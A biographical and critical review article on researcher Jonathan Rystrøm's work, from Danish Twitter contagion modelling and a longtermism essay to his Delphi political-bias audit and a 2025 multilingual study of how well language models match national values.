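# Jonathan Rystrøm: career and research on values in language models

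## From cognitive science in Aarhus to AI safety work in 2022

Jonathan Rystrøm, a researcher trained in Denmark and at Oxford, studies how to test AI systems together with the people who use them. He has been a doctoral student in Social Data Science since October 2024, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Jonathan Rystrøm*. In his best-known work, a 2025 study, he, Hannah Rose Kirk and Scott Hale found that when language models get better at a language, they don't reliably get closer to the values of the people who speak it.

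A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text to predict and produce language, and chatbots run on these models. AI alignment is the problem of getting such systems to pursue what people actually want, and AI safety is the wider effort to keep AI from doing serious harm. Many people came to AI safety through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many effective altruists also hold to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a problem profile written for that community, describes the basic worry that machines may outperform humans at many or all tasks within a few decades, and that this could cause severe harm, either by accident, if nobody solves the technical problems, or deliberately. A disaster that ended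 humanity would also end its future, so longtermists give such "existential risks", or X-risks, very high priority.

### Student research at Aarhus

Rystrøm took a BSc in Cognitive Science at Aarhus University, according to the profile *Jonathan Rystrøm* from Reuben College, his Oxford college. His student work was about how people talk to each other online and how to measure that, and it had little to do with AI risk.

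In *SEIZ Matters*, Rystrøm (2020) used models of disease spread to study how two political expressions spread on Danish-language Twitter in 2019. One was *klimatosse* ("climate fool"). The politician Pia Kjærsgaard partly blamed "climate fools" for her party's heavy defeat in that year's European election, and supporters of climate action cheerfully adopted the insult. The other was "Paludan", after Rasmus Paludan, a far-right politician who burned the Quran in public and whose party ran in the national election. The paper appeared in a student linguistics journal in July 2020. At the time, Rystrøm listed his main interests as social media behaviour and natural language processing.

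The simpler model, SI, divides users into susceptible users, who have not yet tweeted the expression, and infected users, who have. A susceptible user tweets it immediately after contact with an infected one. The SEIZ model adds "exposed" users, who have seen the expression and wait before tweeting it, and "skeptics", who have seen it and will never tweet it. An exposed user can start tweeting it after repeated contact, or spontaneously after a delay. The spontaneous route represents all influences outside Twitter, such as television news. Both models use differential equations to describe the size of each group over time. Rystrøm adjusted their parameters to bring the predicted number of infected users as close as possible to the actual running total of people who had tweeted the expression.

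SEIZ fit the *klimatosse* data, which covered 2,533 users over two weeks, much better than SI did, with an average error of 15.2 users against 145.3. The gap was narrower for Paludan, with 10,338 users over nearly eight weeks and average errors of 163.5 and 213.8. Rystrøm then used the fitted groups to interpret what had happened. The *klimatosse* model started with 1,562 users already exposed, which fits a word that came from a speech rather than from Twitter, and it had almost no skeptics. The Paludan model had many more skeptics, and the tweets about him were more negative. Rystrøm suggested that people who knew about the controversy had kept quiet because joining in would hurt them socially.

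The model's curve matches the data, but its social explanation is closer to a plausible guess. A model with more parameters will usually fit better even if it is wrong. Rystrøm raised this objection himself and replied that he wanted to describe the spread, not predict it, and that the *klimatosse* data were too smooth for the model to be fitting noise. His reply only partly answers the objection, because he had no figure for how many users the word could have reached and estimated one by fitting the model, along with the starting sizes of the groups. He also admitted that the starting number of susceptible users might have been far lower without affecting the fit of the infected curve. The data therefore barely constrained at least one quantity that the interpretation depends on. The model also implied that *klimatosse* would keep spreading for a while, although Google searches for it had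 dropped off after a week, and Rystrøm warned readers not to extrapolate.

The publication list on Rystrøm's website also includes *The Danish Gigaword Corpus* (2021), which he wrote with fifteen co-authors. The corpus is a body of Danish text that he describes as foundational for research on processing the language.

Rystrøm worked on a third project, *CogNet*, with Esben Kran, a fellow student who later turned Rystrøm's career towards AI safety. In March 2021 they began to map how one year group of cognitive science students at Aarhus had kept in touch before and during the Covid-19 lockdown. Twenty-eight students offered a year and a half of their private Facebook messages, though one dropped out. Each student ran a script that reduced their downloaded messages to dates, times and scrambled names, and Kran and Rystrøm scrambled the names a second time before deleting both keys. They measured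 the ties between students by counting a direct message as 1 and a message to a group of *n* people as 1/(*n* − 1) for each recipient, so a message to a group of five added a quarter to each of four ties. The project page sets out the data and the analysis code but gives no findings.

### Apart Research

Kran went to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022 to look for work on brain-computer interfaces. By his own account in Apart Research's biography of him, he ended up talking to AI safety researchers, who made him reconsider how soon to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. He had also noticed that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was writing more than 15% of his code. He founded Apart Research soon afterwards. It is now a non-profit lab that runs three-day research hackathons and a fellowship, and it lists among its results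 alumni at established safety organisations and a prominent 2025 conference paper. The earliest hackathon among Kran's forum posts dates from September 2022.

Rystrøm was at Apart Research by April. On 12 April, the organization asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, what frustrated them about working in AI safety or effective altruism. It planned to hold more than 40 interviews, collect more than 100 survey responses, and then publish a summary with possible solutions. Kran took the interviews in the United States and "Jonathan" took those in the EU. In calls of about half an hour, the interviewer would ask "why" repeatedly to get beneath the first complaint, have the person rank their problems, and finish by asking what they thought the community did well.

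The post gives no surname, but Rystrøm commented underneath it that he worked for Apart with Kran. The public record gives no job title or dates for his time there, and neither of his Oxford profiles mentions Apart.

Apart had already posted an initial list of complaints about the field. Leading researchers disagreed about definitions and about how to solve alignment, and the theories of one institute, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), dominated people's thinking. Researchers fixated on single ways that AI might go wrong, and nobody could tell how much progress the field had made. In his comment, Rystrøm wrote that he thought several of these problems arose because AI safety was "pre-paradigmatic". Its researchers did not yet share a framework for deciding which questions matter and what counts as an answer. If that was right, he wrote, it might be better to try more new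 directions, at the expense of pushing further along existing ones. He also wanted a more positive culture in which people would try unusual ideas and see where they led.

Rystrøm added that the advice depends on how soon one expects powerful AI. Exploration takes a long time to produce results, so someone who expects powerful AI in thirty years can spend a decade on odd ideas, but someone who expects it in five probably can't. He did not say which he believed, so his comment is more useful for identifying the problem than for deciding what to do about it. He also asked readers to discount his enthusiasm because he worked on the project.

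Two other items on the list are close to his later work at Oxford. People complained that tests of current models were mostly ad hoc and that AI safety had very few benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to compare systems. Nothing connects the list to his later choice of subject, but he would have known about the gap early on.

### Low-key longtermism

In the same year as the pain-points project, which studied people already in the field, Rystrøm wrote about the views of people outside it. *Low-key Longtermism* (2022) was an entry in a "red-teaming challenge", in which effective altruists criticised their own movement's ideas. It starts with a pollster in an imaginary world who asks a stranger for the three most important issues. The stranger names traffic, immigration and a flourishing future for humanity, and the pollster records this as a typical answer. It would be a very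 odd answer in the real world, where Rystrøm observed that even the parents of effective altruists are seldom longtermists.

He blamed the way longtermists presented their ideas. They usually asked newcomers either to work through hard questions in utilitarian philosophy or to face the prospect of human extinction, and few people can live with that dread every day. He wanted a version of longtermism that people could support without knowing the philosophy or even the word.

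His model was Danish climate politics. As he described it, nearly everyone in Denmark agrees that climate change is man-made and important, though the right wants to address it through markets and the left through regulation. Most Danes have not gone vegan, stopped flying or given away much of their income, but they are glad that capable people are working on the problem and disapprove of politicians who do too little. Rystrøm wanted the long-term future to have the same mild, widespread support. He knew that this went against the habits of effective altruists, who would prefer one wholly committed person to ten people who are each a tenth as committed, because they think a few exceptional people have most of the impact.

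He proposed the slogan "Create a better future for our grandchildren". It had to be concrete and relatable, but broad enough to cover everything from AI safety to pandemic prevention. He thought mentioning grandchildren would make listeners think 30 to 100 years ahead, far enough for those risks to matter. As precedents, he cited Japan's Future Design movement, which tries to give future generations a part in democratic decisions, and a Haudenosaunee principle of considering how a decision will affect the next seven generations.

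A hundred years is not long by longtermist standards, though. The philosophical case depends heavily on the enormous number of people who might live after that, while a voter who accepts the slogan has agreed only to care about people they may well meet. Rystrøm seems to have recognized this, since he writes of the "semi long term future" in his conclusion. The slogan keeps the causes but drops most of the philosophy, which seems worthwhile if the dangers are likely to arrive within a lifetime, but not if the distant future is what makes them a priority.

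Rystrøm claimed three benefits. The first was democratic legitimacy, since AI and the attempts to govern it would affect everyone, and politicians would find it easier to act, perhaps even to agree on treaties, with public support. Second, he expected a wider pool of talent, because gifted people who wanted to do good were choosing climate change or global health over AI safety, which he guessed most of them found too weird. Third, longtermists would find it easier to explain themselves. Someone who studied inverse scaling, where models get worse at some tasks as they grow larger, could tell their family that understanding neural networks would make a better future for the grandchildren.

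He then set out four objections of his own:

- Wide support might dilute a movement that had gained a lot from its openness to strange ideas and from a few very driven people. Rystrøm answered that this was a branding strategy, and that the core organisations would carry on as before. Climate activism has room for the occasional marcher as well as the full-time radical.
- The subject might become a partisan one, as climate change and pandemic policy had in the United States. He took this seriously, but held that decisions of this size need democratic discussion, and that solutions from a small elite would fare worse. He also worried that a single fanatic might do something terrible in longtermism's name, which was a reason to spread the slogan and keep the term out of it.
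- Effective altruism hardly needed another "ism". He agreed, and meant the label only as shorthand among strategists.
- Changing people's minds is very hard, and the effort might do more good if it went to a few promising individuals. He replied that the climate movement had broadly succeeded, after many years and a lot of work.

That last answer concedes a lot, and a commenter named James challenged it. He accepted that climate change had ample democratic legitimacy, but said that bringing longtermism to the same level, for the same returns from government, would be an "abysmal" use of effort. Rystrøm replied that by legitimacy he had meant making long-term policies respectable more than getting voters to pressure politicians, and that this would help the policy work effective altruists were already doing. This is more modest and easier to defend, but it is a retreat from the post's claim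 that popular support would make it easier to get politicians to care.

James found the argument about talent the most plausible of the three, but asked why targeted recruitment wouldn't be cheaper and faster. Rystrøm thought that depended on whether anyone can tell in advance who will have a large impact. If nobody can, he thought it better to reach as many people as possible. He said he was quite uncertain about this, and that organisations might lack the capacity to hire the newcomers anyway. He conceded that ease of explanation was only "nice to have". He also agreed that much of the proposal's appeal was that it would make life more pleasant for effective altruists, and that there were more cost-effective ways to do that.

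The slogan sounded a bit nationalist to James, perhaps because it resembled the "14 words", a white supremacist slogan about securing a future for white children. Rystrøm, who had never heard of the "14 words", called the similarity unfortunate and said he had offered the wording only as an illustration.

Kran, who disclosed that he worked with Rystrøm, was warmer. He called the framing superb and thought existing framings risked radicalising or estranging people. Rystrøm thanked him and returned to James's point about cost-effectiveness. He wrote that if anything came of the post, it should be a renewed search for better framings. In September 2022, Rystrøm started a master's degree at Oxford.

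## Master's degree at Oxford, consulting in Denmark and the return for a doctorate

The Oxford Internet Institute is a research and teaching department of the University of Oxford. Dutton recalls in *Personal Reflections on Twenty-Five Years of the Oxford Internet Institute* that when it was getting started in 2001, someone asked one of the people involved why the internet needed an institute when the telephone had never had one. One reason is that people now leave a record of much of what they do. Social data science uses those records to study society through large-scale measurement, statistical models and experiments, according to the institute's *Social Data Science* page. Rystrøm had already done this kind of work at Aarhus with tweets and Facebook messages.

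He was a master's student at the institute until September 2023, according to its profile of him. OpenAI released ChatGPT during his first term, and people soon began arguing about its politics. Some on the American right called it "woke", while critical scholars said that language models reproduced old prejudices. OpenAI said it trained its systems to be neutral, particularly on controversial topics. Rystrøm wanted to know what neutrality could mean for such systems and whether it was desirable.

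### The Delphi audit

In June 2023, while still a master's student, Rystrøm published *Apolitical Intelligence?* as its sole author. In the paper, he tested these questions on Delphi, a language model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had built to make moral judgments.

Delphi's makers started with an 11-billion-parameter model that some of them had helped train on commonsense reasoning. They trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday situations with moral verdicts from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The approach was loosely based on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to work out ethical principles from people's considered judgments. Given a statement, Delphi returned probabilities for "yes", "no" and "neutral", depending on whether it classed the statement as ethical. Critics had already objected that a machine that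 gives moral verdicts does more than describe what people think. Rystrøm asked whether Delphi even represented American moral opinion, a narrower question that he thought nobody had asked.

Delphi was convenient to audit because its makers had published their training data and methods, and because it gave probabilities as well as answers. Its lead author, Liwei Jiang, set up access for Rystrøm.

Rystrøm took his public opinion data from ISideWith, a website where people answer political questions and learn which party suits them. He used its American results on social issues such as abortion, the death penalty and hate speech, broken down by party. He turned each question into a statement, so "Should hate speech be protected under the First Amendment?" became a claim that it should be. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, so he had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo write three variations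 of each statement, which gave him 84 prompts on 21 topics.

He first tested whether Delphi was less certain about questions that divide the public. He measured this division, which he called "contention", as 4 × (share in favour) × (share against). An even split scores 1, a 90–10 split 0.36 and unanimity 0. He measured Delphi's uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one answer and, on his scale, 1 when it spreads the probability equally over all three.

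Rystrøm found no relationship between Delphi's uncertainty and the topics' contention scores (a coefficient of 0, p = 0.37) and concluded that Delphi was poorly calibrated. But his regression would have produced a coefficient and standard error that both round to zero almost regardless of how Delphi behaved. It gave each topic its own baseline, and each topic had only one contention score, however he worded the statement. The baselines could therefore account for all the variation in contention, leaving none for Delphi's uncertainty to explain.

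His scatter plot is better evidence. Most of Delphi's answers were close to certain, whether or not the public agreed on the topic, and the less certain ones were on topics that varied widely in how controversial they were. So he was probably right that Delphi was overconfident, but 21 topics are too few to establish much about how its confidence varied with public disagreement.

Rystrøm offered several explanations. One was "mode collapse", where a model trained on human preferences narrows to a small range of responses. Another was that majority views in a large dataset drown out minority ones. He also noted that one of Delphi's source datasets had been filtered to keep only "commonsense" situations. This last seems the most direct explanation, since a model trained mostly on easy moral questions has little chance to learn which ones are hard.

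### The political skew

The second test compared Delphi with supporters of 12 parties and with ISideWith's users as a whole. Rystrøm treated Delphi's output as a prediction of the percentage who would say yes, and scored alignment as 1 minus the size of the error. If 70% of a group said yes and Delphi's figure was 90%, the alignment was 0.8.

Alignment with all users averaged 0.61, so Delphi missed their figure by 39 percentage points on average. The average miss was about 28 points for Democrats, whose alignment score was 0.11 higher, and 56 points for Republicans, whose score was 0.17 lower. The closest match was the Peace and Freedom Party, a small left-wing party, at 0.15 above the overall score. Socialists and Greens also scored above the overall figure, while Libertarians and the conservative Constitution Party scored below it.

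These figures come from the paper's appendix. In the main text, Rystrøm gave 0.14 for the Republican gap and 0.12 for Peace and Freedom, and reported that eight parties differed significantly from the overall average, compared with ten in the appendix. Both sets of figures show Delphi leaning left.

The size of the lean is harder to trust because of how he chose and worded the statements. He worded all 21 affirmatively to make comparison easier, and only about four express a conservative position, such as letting states fly the Confederate flag on government property, so a model that approved of nearly everything would look left-wing. Reversing half of the statements would have checked for this. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) later gave excessive agreement as one reason not to question models so directly.

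Delphi's confidence also complicates the comparison between parties and the public as a whole. When 95% of a party's supporters favour something, the party's position is close to a confident "yes", while the public, which mixes opposing parties, is nearer the middle. Almost any overconfident model would therefore match some party better than the average. This makes the gap between Democrats and Republicans more informative than the finding that Delphi fit some groups better than the whole.

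A third difficulty, which Rystrøm pointed out himself, is that ISideWith's users are probably younger, richer and better educated than Americans in general. He therefore could not fully separate Delphi's bias from the website's. Still, a left lean in Delphi is plausible, because the crowd workers behind its training data skewed young and other researchers had reported a similar lean in ChatGPT.

### Whether a model can be neutral

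Rystrøm interpreted the results through data feminism, an approach that focuses on who has power over data and whom the data leaves out. Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein popularised the approach in a 2020 book.

He doubted that developers could make a neutral model. Crowd workers do not represent the public, and even if they did, a few very active ones often supply a large share of the judgments. Refusing to take a position is often a position too, and people disagree about what neutrality means. For example, a model that answers questions about climate change could follow the scientific consensus or make room for sceptics, and he saw no agreed way to choose between them.

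He also thought that aiming for neutrality could do harm. If a company calls its model neutral when the model reproduces the views of a dominant group, those views start to look like fact, and people who don't share them lose standing.

Rystrøm warned that letting each user choose a model's values could deepen polarisation and help people target misinformation. He described one possible compromise, a three-level scheme that Hannah Rose Kirk, Scott Hale and two colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023. National law would set limits that nobody could change, such as a ban on hate speech. The company offering an application could choose an ideology within those limits, and users could then adjust the model further. He wanted developers to state the biases they expected in a model instead of claiming that it had none.

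The climate example holds up well, because somebody has to decide which disputes deserve an even-handed answer, and more data won't settle that. But this only rules out perfect neutrality. The degree of partiality still matters a great deal, as it does with judges, who can't be perfectly impartial either.

Delphi was also a poor test of what a chatbot could do. It could only class a statement as acceptable, unacceptable or neutral, so Rystrøm judged its neutrality by how well it matched public opinion. A chatbot could set out the arguments on abortion well enough for each side to recognise its own view. That would be neutral in a useful sense even if it didn't match public opinion, and the audit is not evidence either way on whether a chatbot can do this.

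The results also don't fit well with Rystrøm's claim that supposedly neutral models amplify the dominant view, because Delphi matched a tiny left-wing party better than it matched the public. He could reply that the dominant group here was the people who supplied the training data, not the American majority. But then the problem is partly a bad sample, which developers could improve, and that weakens the case against even trying for neutrality.

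His advice about disclosure still holds, because it is useful whether or not neutrality is possible. It needs good measurement, though, since a developer can't disclose a bias that nobody has found. The three-level scheme solves less of the problem. Many users would presumably never change the settings, so whoever chose the defaults would still decide what values most people got.

Rystrøm acknowledged that Delphi was an experimental model that wasn't widely deployed, and that his method might not work on commercial systems, which may not reveal the probabilities behind their answers. The numbers are now historical results for one research model and shouldn't be used to judge current chatbots.

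### Consulting and the doctorate

Reuben College says Rystrøm has also worked as a technical consultant on large language models, helping some of Denmark's leading companies adopt them responsibly. The college names no employer or clients and gives no dates, but he may well have done this work in the year between his two Oxford degrees. Tabular Editor, a software company that publishes articles by him, credits him with several years as a data scientist. If that is right, some of those years must have come before Oxford or overlapped with his studies, because only about a year separated his master's from his doctorate.

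His articles for the company are about using language models with "semantic models", the layer of definitions that business software uses to interpret the figures in a database. They cover querying and documenting semantic models with a language model, and the security risks of doing so. The articles are practical and written for people who build company reports. They have little to do with the ethics of neutrality, although the one on security reflects his interest in what can go wrong when an organisation adopts a language model.

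He returned to the institute in October 2024 for his doctorate, which Oxford calls a DPhil. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), which he co-wrote, acknowledges support for him from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder.

Rystrøm does not appear to have explained in public why he moved from Apart Research to this line of work, but the Delphi paper contains a few hints. In it he cited both posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, and scholars who sharply criticise that community. He also called the audit a stepping stone towards research on models in other languages and cultures, on personalisation, and on widely used systems such as ChatGPT. His 2025 study compares four languages and includes OpenAI's models, which appears to follow that plan. But most papers end by suggesting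 further research, and he has not said that one project led to the other.

### Hannah Rose Kirk and Scott Hale

Rystrøm's co-authors on the 2025 study had already been studying whose preferences shape language models. Developers commonly train a chatbot by asking people which of several answers they prefer and adjusting the model to produce more answers like those. The people they ask therefore have some influence over how the chatbot answers everyone else. Kirk, Hale and their colleagues had warned of a "tyranny of the crowdworkers" in their 2023 paper, and Rystrøm borrowed the phrase for his Delphi audit well before the three published together.

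Kirk took the same master's degree two years before him and began her doctorate in September 2021. The question behind all her AI research is "who decides how AI systems behave", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Hannah Rose Kirk*. A more recent profile from the institute also lists her as a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

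She led PRISM, a 2024 dataset of the answers people preferred in conversations with language models. It drew on 1,500 participants in 75 countries, according to the page of the Oxford Internet Institute's *Equitable Access to Quality Information Lab (eaqilab)*, which Hale leads. PRISM won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Rystrøm and colleagues pointed out that the data is mostly in English. This limit matters for Rystrøm's work because a Dane who talks to a model in English may not want the same things from it in Danish.

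*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a later, larger study of 15,000 people, with representative samples from five countries. Their preferences varied substantially more than the answers of 21 leading models did. The usual ways of collecting preferences failed to capture this variety because people had to choose between answers that were too similar, so asking a wider range of people won't help much on its own.

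Hale's doctorate, which he finished in 2015, was about how the design of social media platforms affects how much information crosses between languages, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Scott A. Hale*. He became the institute's director in January 2026 and Professor of Social Data Science that August, and he is also director of research at Meedan, a technology non-profit, according to the institute's *Professor Scott A. Hale*. He co-directed the Social Data Science master's until December 2020, before Rystrøm arrived.

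Neither of Rystrøm's Oxford profiles names his doctoral supervisor. In the Delphi paper he thanked "my thesis supervisor" without giving a name. Kirk and Hale are his co-authors, but public sources do not show whether either has supervised him.

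## The 2025 study of language ability and cultural values

The Delphi audit compared one English-language model with American opinion. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm and colleagues studied nine chat models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' values more closely, and whether models lean towards American values regardless of the language they are using.

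The study's result wasn't obvious in advance. A model trained on more Danish text has presumably learned more of what Danes think. But companies train models mostly on English text and have often paid American crowd workers to rate the models' answers.

The three authors posted the paper online in February 2025, revised it in August and published it that September in the proceedings of a workshop in Varna, Bulgaria. The August revision covered six models from two families, Google's Gemma 2 and OpenAI's "turbo" series. For the published version, they added three OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI and changed how they scored the answers, and some of the results reversed.

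### Turning opinions into numbers

Rystrøm and his co-authors defined cultural alignment as how well a model reproduces the distribution of opinions in a population. The definition draws on research into pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve people with differing values rather than one average set of values. For example, about 8% of Danes oppose abortion, compared with nearly 40% of Americans. When a culturally aligned model writes about Danes, few of them should therefore oppose abortion.

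Rystrøm and colleagues took their human data from the World Values Survey (WVS) and the European Values Study. The WVS has run since 1981, and its organisers translate the questionnaire into any language that is the first language of at least 15% of a country's people, according to Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. The joint data, from 2017 to 2022, cover 92 countries. Rystrøm and colleagues picked questions with a clear "for" and "against", on subjects such as divorce, cheating on taxes, trust in the press and whether men have more right to a job when work is scarce. For each question, they calculated a value polarity score, which is the share of people in favour, weighted to match the population. If 80% of Danish respondents supported same-sex marriage, Denmark's score on that question would be 0.8.

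To get matching scores from the models, they asked each one to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic and to summarise the ten interviews, instead of questioning it directly. The prompt named no country, so only its language indicated who the citizens were.

According to the August revision, the authors varied the prompts by combining 35 topics, five wordings of each topic and ten versions of the instructions. They sampled 300 of the 1,750 possible prompts. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo translated these from English, and the authors checked the translations by hand. Every model got 300 prompts in each language. Some answers were in the wrong language or format, which left between 111 and 299 usable answers for each combination of model and language.

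A second OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, judged whether each imaginary citizen was for the topic, against it or neither. The score was the share of citizens who were for the topic, excluding the "neither" answers, so seven for, one against and two neither gave 7/8, or 0.875.

The last step was to compare the model's scores with the survey's by Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the topics. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, a population's scores on five topics might be 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and a model's 0.8, 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Only the top two topics are swapped, so the differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. With five topics, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24), or 0.9.

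### The two regressions

To answer the first question, Rystrøm and his co-authors used a regression that predicts a model's cultural alignment from its multilingual capability, measured as its average score on a set of benchmarks in the relevant language. The regression fits a separate slope for each model family in each language. A positive slope means that the family's more capable models match the survey better. Each model also gets its own baseline, because repeated answers from one model tend to be similar.

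The regression also adjusts for self-consistency, which is how closely a model's value polarity scores agree when it is asked about the same topics again. Noise lowers correlations. If a model's repeated scores correlate at 0.5 and the survey's at 0.8, the model would be expected to correlate with the survey at only about √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.63, even if its underlying opinions matched the population's perfectly. A more consistent model can therefore look better aligned without having learned anything about the culture.

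The second regression compares a model's alignment with US opinion to its alignment with opinion in the countries where the prompt's language is spoken natively. If the model aligns more closely with US opinion, it has a US-centric bias in that language. For English, the comparison is with other English-speaking countries, such as the United Kingdom and Kenya.

### What they found

Gemma models became better aligned as they became more capable, in all four languages. The other two families did not show a consistent pattern:

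| Family | English | Danish | Dutch | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| OLMo | 0.068 (not significant) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.008 (not significant) |
| OpenAI | −0.24 | 0.053 (not significant) | 0.049 (not significant) | −0.30 |

The numbers are the slopes from the first regression. After the adjustment for consistency, OpenAI's more capable models were worse aligned in English and Portuguese.

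All the models were less consistent than people. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the survey's respondents, the human scores correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country. More consistent models had clearly higher alignment, with coefficients between 0.405 and 0.723. The best alignment score in the study was around 0.7.

All nine models showed US-centric bias in English and Portuguese, one did in Danish, and none did in Dutch. Bias did not steadily rise or fall within any model family. Rystrøm and his co-authors suggested that text in Danish and Dutch comes mostly from one country each, which gives a model a more uniform picture of local values, while text in English and Portuguese comes from several countries.

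To explain the difference between model families, Rystrøm and colleagues proposed that greater capability helps a weak model follow the instructions, but that beyond some threshold the preferences of developers and annotators matter more. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's models differ too little in Danish for an effect to be easily seen. In their benchmark table from August, Danish scores average about 30% for the smallest Gemma model and 66% for the largest, but only 67% to 74% across OpenAI's three models. This doesn't explain the negative slope in English, where OpenAI's averages ran from 60% to 88%. But the English benchmarks included school mathematics and programming, so "multilingual capability" there is closer to general ability than to command of English.

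Each slope also depends on only three models. Hundreds of answers make the estimate of each model's alignment more precise, but they don't make up for having so few models, and the regression doesn't account for a model being unusually good or bad in one language. The reported statistical significance is therefore probably overstated. This matters little for the paper's main claim, that better language ability doesn't guarantee better alignment, though it would matter a lot for a claim that the two are unrelated, which the Gemma results contradict anyway.

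The adjustment for consistency is also debatable. Rystrøm and his co-authors made it to separate real cultural adaptation from a drop in noise. But more capable models may be better aligned partly because they are more consistent, and users benefit from better alignment whatever its cause. Holding consistency fixed could therefore hide some of the gain.

### The results that reversed

In the August revision, OpenAI's slope was significantly positive in English (0.11) and significantly negative in Dutch (−0.19). In the published paper, the English slope is negative and the Dutch slope is flat. The findings on American bias changed even more. In August, five of six models leaned towards the US in Dutch and none did in Portuguese, nearly the opposite of the results published a month later. The best alignment score rose from about 0.4 in August to about 0.7 in the published paper.

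The most likely cause of the reversals is the change in the model used to label the answers. The August revision used gpt-3.5-turbo. For the published version, the authors switched to gpt-4.1-mini, gave it an example of a statement for and a statement against each topic, and compared its labels with their own on 200 statements. The labels matched 91% of the time, and the resulting value polarity scores were off by 4.5 percentage points on average. The authors also changed how they measured and adjusted for consistency, so the new model may not be the only cause. The published paper doesn't discuss the reversals.

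The published figures deserve more trust because the authors checked the labels. Still, the ranking of languages by American bias changes with the scoring, so it would be unwise to rely on it. Whichever scoring is used, Gemma improved in every language, OpenAI's models did not, and every model leaned towards the US in English.

### Problems with the design

The study's most obvious weakness is that it uses language as a stand-in for culture. Someone who writes to a chatbot in English could be from Lagos or Toronto, and Dutch is spoken in Belgium as well as the Netherlands. Rystrøm and his co-authors replied that users rarely state their nationality, so a test that names a country would show how well a model can imitate a culture when told to, not what it does by default. They also found that a model's answers agreed less between languages than within one, so language clearly had some effect.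 That is a good reason for using language, but a low score in Danish could mean either that the model has learned little about Danish values or that a Danish prompt doesn't lead it to apply them.

Later studies suggest that prompt language is an unreliable cue. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested 10 models in 11 languages and found that naming a culture improved alignment more than switching language did, and that doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), native-language prompts moved Claude towards more collectivist answers and Gemini towards more individualist ones, while GPT-5.4's answers depended mainly on the country the user claimed to be from.

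Liu and colleagues got a more favourable result. Matching the prompt's language to the country improved alignment in over 82% of 240 comparisons, and it helped even when the prompt also named the country. For China, the average score rose from 0.81 to 0.84 with Chinese prompts, and to 0.86 when those prompts also named the country. Liu and colleagues asked models to estimate the percentage of people choosing each answer, whereas *LLMs and Cultural Values* made models pick a single option, which may explain some of the disagreement. Language seems to carry some cultural information, but how much of it a model uses seems to depend on the model and the form of the question.

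For-or-against scoring also discards a lot of information. Someone who finds divorce barely acceptable counts the same as someone who sees nothing wrong with it. Rystrøm and his co-authors said they did this for simplicity. Spearman correlation then discards the size of the scores, so a model with scores of 0.54, 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46 would match the invented population above perfectly, even though that population has strong majorities and the model's scores show a nearly even split on every topic. The difference between Danish and American views on abortion would matter only if it changed abortion's rank among the topics. The measure is therefore much looser than the definition of cultural alignment it is supposed to capture.

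National opinions also resemble each other closely. In the study's own comparison of countries, the correlations are mostly between 0.7 and 0.95. A model could therefore score fairly well for Denmark by learning what people in rich countries generally approve of, and nothing specific to Danes. One country's survey would usually predict another country's opinions about as well as the best model did, or better.

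The encouraging result for Dutch has the same problem. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that models tend towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, even when prompted in other languages. A model that matches Dutch opinion in Dutch may therefore not be adapting to the language. A better test would be whether its answers move closer to Dutch opinion when the prompt changes from English to Dutch.

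The four languages are all European in origin, and none is short of training text by world standards. Rystrøm and his co-authors acknowledged this and suggested adding Spanish, Swahili and Japanese. They had also tried Llama and Mistral models but dropped them because some answered in English whatever the prompt's language and others didn't follow the instructions. In the August revision, they added that comparing whole nations may be too simple. Wightman, Bied and De Bie later supported this in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), using survey data from 50,116 people in Europe and Israel. They avoided the WVS partly because models have probably seen its questions and results in training. Models matched richer and better-educated people more closely, and a person's country explained about as much of the variation as 15 social characteristics combined.

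The imaginary interviews measure how a model predicts other people would answer. Rystrøm and his coauthors chose this format as more natural than a questionnaire, but few users ask a chatbot for ten imaginary interviews. A model could predict Danish opinion accurately and still give a Danish user advice that reflects American assumptions, and the reverse is also possible.

### What newer research adds

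The nine models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current chatbots. The general finding may still hold, and several studies from 2026 provide evidence on whether it does.

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) from the AI company Cohere's research lab looked for a cause in the training data. They had a language model tag 5.6 million examples from public datasets for cultural content, such as local customs, holidays, food and opinions. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses text like that found on the web. Developers then do "post-training" to make the model follow instructions, give answers people like and reason through problems. About 65% of the examples from a large collection of web text had cultural content, compared with 12% in a dataset for following instructions, 18% in one for preferences and under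 1% in one for reasoning, which was mostly mathematics.

They also found that adding languages to a dataset brought in more places but soon stopped raising the share of examples with cultural content. That share depended more on how people had collected the data. Volunteers around the world wrote examples specifically for the Aya dataset, and 68% of those examples had cultural content.

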